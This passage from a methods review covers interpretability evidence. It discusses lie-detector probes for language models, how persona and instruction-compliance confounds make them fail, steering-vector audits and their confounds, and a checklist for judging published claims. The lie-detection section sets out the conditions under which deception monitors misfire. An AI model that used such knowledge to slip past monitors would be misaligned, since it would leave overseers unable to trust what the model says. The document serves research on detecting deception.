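| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: chat statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

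The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.901 when each answer appeared under its own prompt, but only 0.328 when the answers shared a persona. Six of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.862 and 0.941 with separate prompts, so a paper that tested only that setup could have reported that lie detectors work on new topics and new speakers.

The compliance set gave the clearest result. Truth and compliance have exactly opposite labels in this set, so an AUROC of 0.032 for truth means 0.968 for compliance. Eight of the nine earlier versions ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one more often than not. The exception scored 0.956 for truth, but it got every comparison wrong on persona belief.

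The probes might instead have failed because the true answers were unexpected, since a model playing a conspiracy theorist wouldn't have written them. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by placing the true and false answers after the assistant prompt, where the false ones are unexpected. The "Did you lie?" probe then scored 0.991, so unexpected text alone can't explain its earlier failure.

The study also shows how little a test on inputs from the same source as the training data can reveal. The researchers normally chose each probe's layer by its score on held-out training examples. For the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, this method selected layer 4, where the probe scored only 0.645 on the persona answers under their own prompts and 0.472 under a shared persona. The results in the table come from layer 22, which the researchers chose using a separate set of role-play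 scenes.

### What the new probe's success shows

The new probe's training data include questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction to always answer "No". The researchers inserted both answers and labelled "Yes" as true, although it disobeys the instruction and the model would hardly ever give it. Because truth was already opposed to compliance and likelihood in training, the probe's perfect scores on the three confounder sets are not very surprising, as the researchers point out.

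The persona answers are a better test, because the training data contain no such characters. Adding the instructions to answer wrongly, without any new topics, raised the shared-persona score of the chat-statement probe from 0.885 to 0.975. This is good evidence that separating truth from compliance and likelihood in the training set caused the improvement.

Under a shared persona, the new probe averaged 0.988 in Gemma 4 but 0.900 in Gemma 3, where it scored only 0.693 for the character of a British wizard. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt did better in Gemma 3, averaging 0.934.

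A probe can pass all three confounder sets and still fail on the personas. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each set but only 0.171 under a shared persona. The researchers conclude that further confounds probably remain.

### True according to whom

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, which is what the model consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. By this definition, a model asked to play a flat-earther lies whenever it stays in character. They chose the definition for safety reasons, because users see the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it.

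This is a sensible target for a monitor that warns about false content. It is less suitable for detecting deception, because a model that writes false dialogue for a wizard isn't deceiving the novelist who asked for it.

The definition also affects what the low scores mean. A sincere conspiracy theorist would be lying if he said that the landing was real. A probe that judged honesty by the character's beliefs would therefore score below 0.5 under a shared persona, as the "Did you lie?" probe did. That probe's score of 0.993 on Nora's arithmetic is some evidence against this explanation, although one stated belief may influence the model less than a whole character.

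The dataset can't separate default belief from truth, because the researchers discarded every question the assistant got wrong, and the two labels always agree on the rest. Questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would separate them, since a probe for default belief should rank the usual error above the correct answer. Such a probe would also fail to flag the assistant's honest mistakes as false.

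### A steering vector that captured an answer label

Opposed inputs can also expose a misleading intervention. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) audited steering vectors that seemed to correct a model's logical errors. Their main model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, classified whether a second statement follows from a first ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Without steering, it labelled every pair "entailment", so it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. That label is right for "Alice is a friend of Bob" followed by "Bob is a friend of Alice", but wrong for "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

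The researchers built the vector from the difference in average activation between items the model answered correctly and items it answered incorrectly. Nearly all the correctly answered items were entailments, and nearly all the others were contradictions, so the answer label almost perfectly predicted whether the model was correct. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound.

Applying the vector only to contradictions raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Testing it on the same kinds of sentence with new names would probably not have exposed a problem, because the label "contradiction" would still have been correct. Trivia questions wouldn't have exposed one either, because their answers don't use these labels.

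Cross-rule transfer applies the vector to rules that the model already handles well. If the vector repairs the model's reasoning, accuracy on these rules should stay the same, but if it biases the model toward answering "contradiction", it should cause errors. On 500 entailment items, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false contradictions.

Two further results support this explanation. Adding the vector only at the final answer token fully reproduced the improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning had no effect. Raising the label's score without changing the activations gave the same accuracy on the original task and three other reasoning benchmarks.

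The collapse is well established only at a steering strength of 1.5, the one the researchers selected. They write that no lower strength restores contradictions without damaging entailments, but they also report 100% accuracy on the mixed set at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Cross-rule transfer also requires a model that starts out accurate. Qwen-3.5-9B got only 45.2% of the entailment items right, and its own vector raised this to 74.2%. This gain doesn't show that the model reasoned better, because the vector pushed it towards "entailment", which was the right label for every item.

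Researchers can also test for a label preference by changing which answer each label stands for. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the steering effect did not reverse with it. Part of the effect stayed with the same literal label.

### What an intervention adds

Like activation patching, steering tests whether the model uses a piece of information, but it adds the whole vector, including any confound in it. In the film-review example, the direction is (0.4, 1.6), where the first number stands for favourable sentiment and the second for exclamation marks. Adding this direction should make the model's text more favourable and fill the text with exclamation marks. A researcher who scores only sentiment will see it rise and may call the direction a sentiment vector.

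If steering has no effect, the layer or the strength may be wrong. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that vectors for mathematical concepts affected the text only within a small range of strengths, and that steering too strongly made it incoherent. The paper calls steering "at best a weak validation" of such vectors.

A positive control makes a failed intervention more informative. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) failed to correct errors in medical answers by steering. It also ran the same code on refusal, which other researchers had already steered successfully. Steering made the model refuse five prompts it had complied with, and steering in the opposite direction left it compliant on all five. Broken code was therefore not the reason steering failed to correct the medical errors.

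### Choosing vectors for comparison

Researchers often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so even a badly confounded steering vector can easily have a larger effect.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tried a harder comparison on a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with users' mistakes. They took the example pairs behind the vector, randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as positive, and averaged the differences again. They set the strength of every vector so that it changed the model's output on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. The real vector had an average effect of 4.23:

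| Comparison vectors | 95th percentile of effect | Stronger than the real vector | Cosine similarity with it of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Randomly swapped pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The second comparison gave p = (1 + 4) / (320 + 1) = 0.016, which is above the 0.01 threshold the researchers had set in advance. But all four stronger vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.80 with the real one, so they were partly copies of it.

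Randomly swapping labels can leave much of the original direction in place. Suppose that 100 pairs all have the same difference, and that random swaps reverse 46 of them. The average difference is 8% as long as before but still points in the original direction, and scaling it up restores its full effect. If the swaps reverse 54 pairs instead, the average points in the opposite direction.

The average effect of many such vectors can therefore be zero even if most of them steer strongly, so a researcher also needs to see how widely the individual effects vary. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), vectors with shuffled labels had an average effect near zero, compared with 0.124 for the real ones. In Yuan and Vlachos's audit, a vector with shuffled labels turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how similar the comparison vectors are to the real one.

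A vector for a competing property is often more informative. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They built each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply that framework and a neutral instruction. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for each framework.

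In all three models tested, prompting for one framework raised its score and lowered the other's, and the two changes differed by about 0.75 to 1 point. The two vectors moved both scores in the same way, and at the strongest setting their effects differed by at most a few hundredths of a point. Some pairs of answers were identical word for word.

The comparison group explains this result. "Apply Kantian ethics" differs from a neutral instruction both in asking for a framework and in which framework it asks for. If the first number represents asking for any framework and the second represents which one, the vectors are roughly (0.97, 0.25) and (0.97, −0.25). The part that distinguished them made up only 5–8% of each vector's squared length.

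The same method did separate an optimistic from a pessimistic tone, so the test can detect a specific vector when one exists. Subtracting one framework's activations from the other's, which removes the shared part, recovered only about a tenth of the gap that prompting produced. The main test used eight dilemmas, and the result held on 24 more.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that passes these comparisons still need not be the direction the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation for weak steering:

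change in logits ≈ α × J × v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is a matrix that describes how small changes in the activation affect each logit. If J × w = 0 for some vector w, then v and v + w change the logits equally. Suppose the logits depend only on the first two entries of a three-number activation. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41.

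The result holds if the researcher works at a single layer, the steering is weak enough for the approximation to hold, some directions have no effect on the logits, and nothing except the model's behaviour restricts the choice of vector. Directions with no effect on the logits aren't guaranteed to exist, because a model usually has far more logits than entries in its residual stream. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that large networks often have such directions. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction with no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

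One paper tested the idea with vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the paper's 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. This is modest evidence, because most random directions do little anyway.

They also compared each difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. Cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. For Llama, the two sentiment vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, yet their effects differed by only 0.19. If both had steered strongly, their effects should have been clearly different, so perhaps neither changed sentiment much. For comparison, reversing the vector in Luo and colleagues'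 study changed its effect from 4.23 to −3.90.

Braun compared steering vectors made from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. Successful steering is therefore evidence that a vector makes text more formal, for example, but not that it is the model's only direction for formality.

### Does steering change only the intended behaviour?

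*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes three things that steering should preserve: general abilities such as fluency, properties closely related to the target, and those related properties on unfamiliar kinds of input. Most earlier studies checked only general abilities. Related properties matter most for interpretation because they are the most likely confounds.

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected the others in a list of 67. In three models, 33–50% of the pairs tested showed a reliable effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering along a random direction. Much of the pattern was a general shift between elaborate and terse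 answers.

Comparing vectors is a poor substitute for measuring side effects. In Ong and colleagues' data, the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. Every such measure is also symmetric, so it can't capture how the effects often differ depending on which trait is steered. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for five traits were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most 0.086, but influenced behaviour along one shared dimension, which the paper calls agency.

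A simple summary is the change in the intended behaviour divided by the largest change in any other behaviour. The researcher can decide beforehand to call a vector specific only if this ratio is at least, say, 1.5. If steering for honesty raises honesty by 0.9 points, length of explanation by 0.8 and politeness by 0.2, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and the vector fails. If the researcher had measured only honesty and politeness, the ratio would have been 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 and the vector would have passed, so the measured behaviours have to include the likely confounds, scored on the same scale. A low ratio doesn't always mean that the vector is confounded, because some behaviours, such as thoroughness and length, naturally go together.

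### A checklist for judging a published claim

Few papers will satisfy every row. A gap usually means that a narrower claim is safer, not that the finding is false.

| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| What does "represents" mean here? | Activations for a claim about response, a classifier for decodability, an intervention for use |
| Could something else predict every label? | A check on the system prompt, source, format and length, each used alone |
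| Which rival explanation would a sceptic try first? | Separate results for inputs on which the rival and the target are opposed |
| Where did the test inputs come from? | Templates, topics and sources that played no part in finding the component |
| How did the researchers choose the component, layer and threshold? | A choice made on separate data, or a result for every option |
| What was the worst result? | Scores for each group and model as well as the average |
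| Does the result depend on one choice of inputs? | A repeat with another comparison group, counterfactual or corpus |
| What did the researchers compare a steering vector with? | A vector for a competing property, or one built from the same texts, as well as random directions |
| What else did steering change? | Effects on related behaviours and likely confounds at the same strength |
| If an intervention failed, could it have worked? | A positive control with the same code and a range of strengths |
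| Is the component's name broader than the evidence? | A name that covers only the kinds of input tested |
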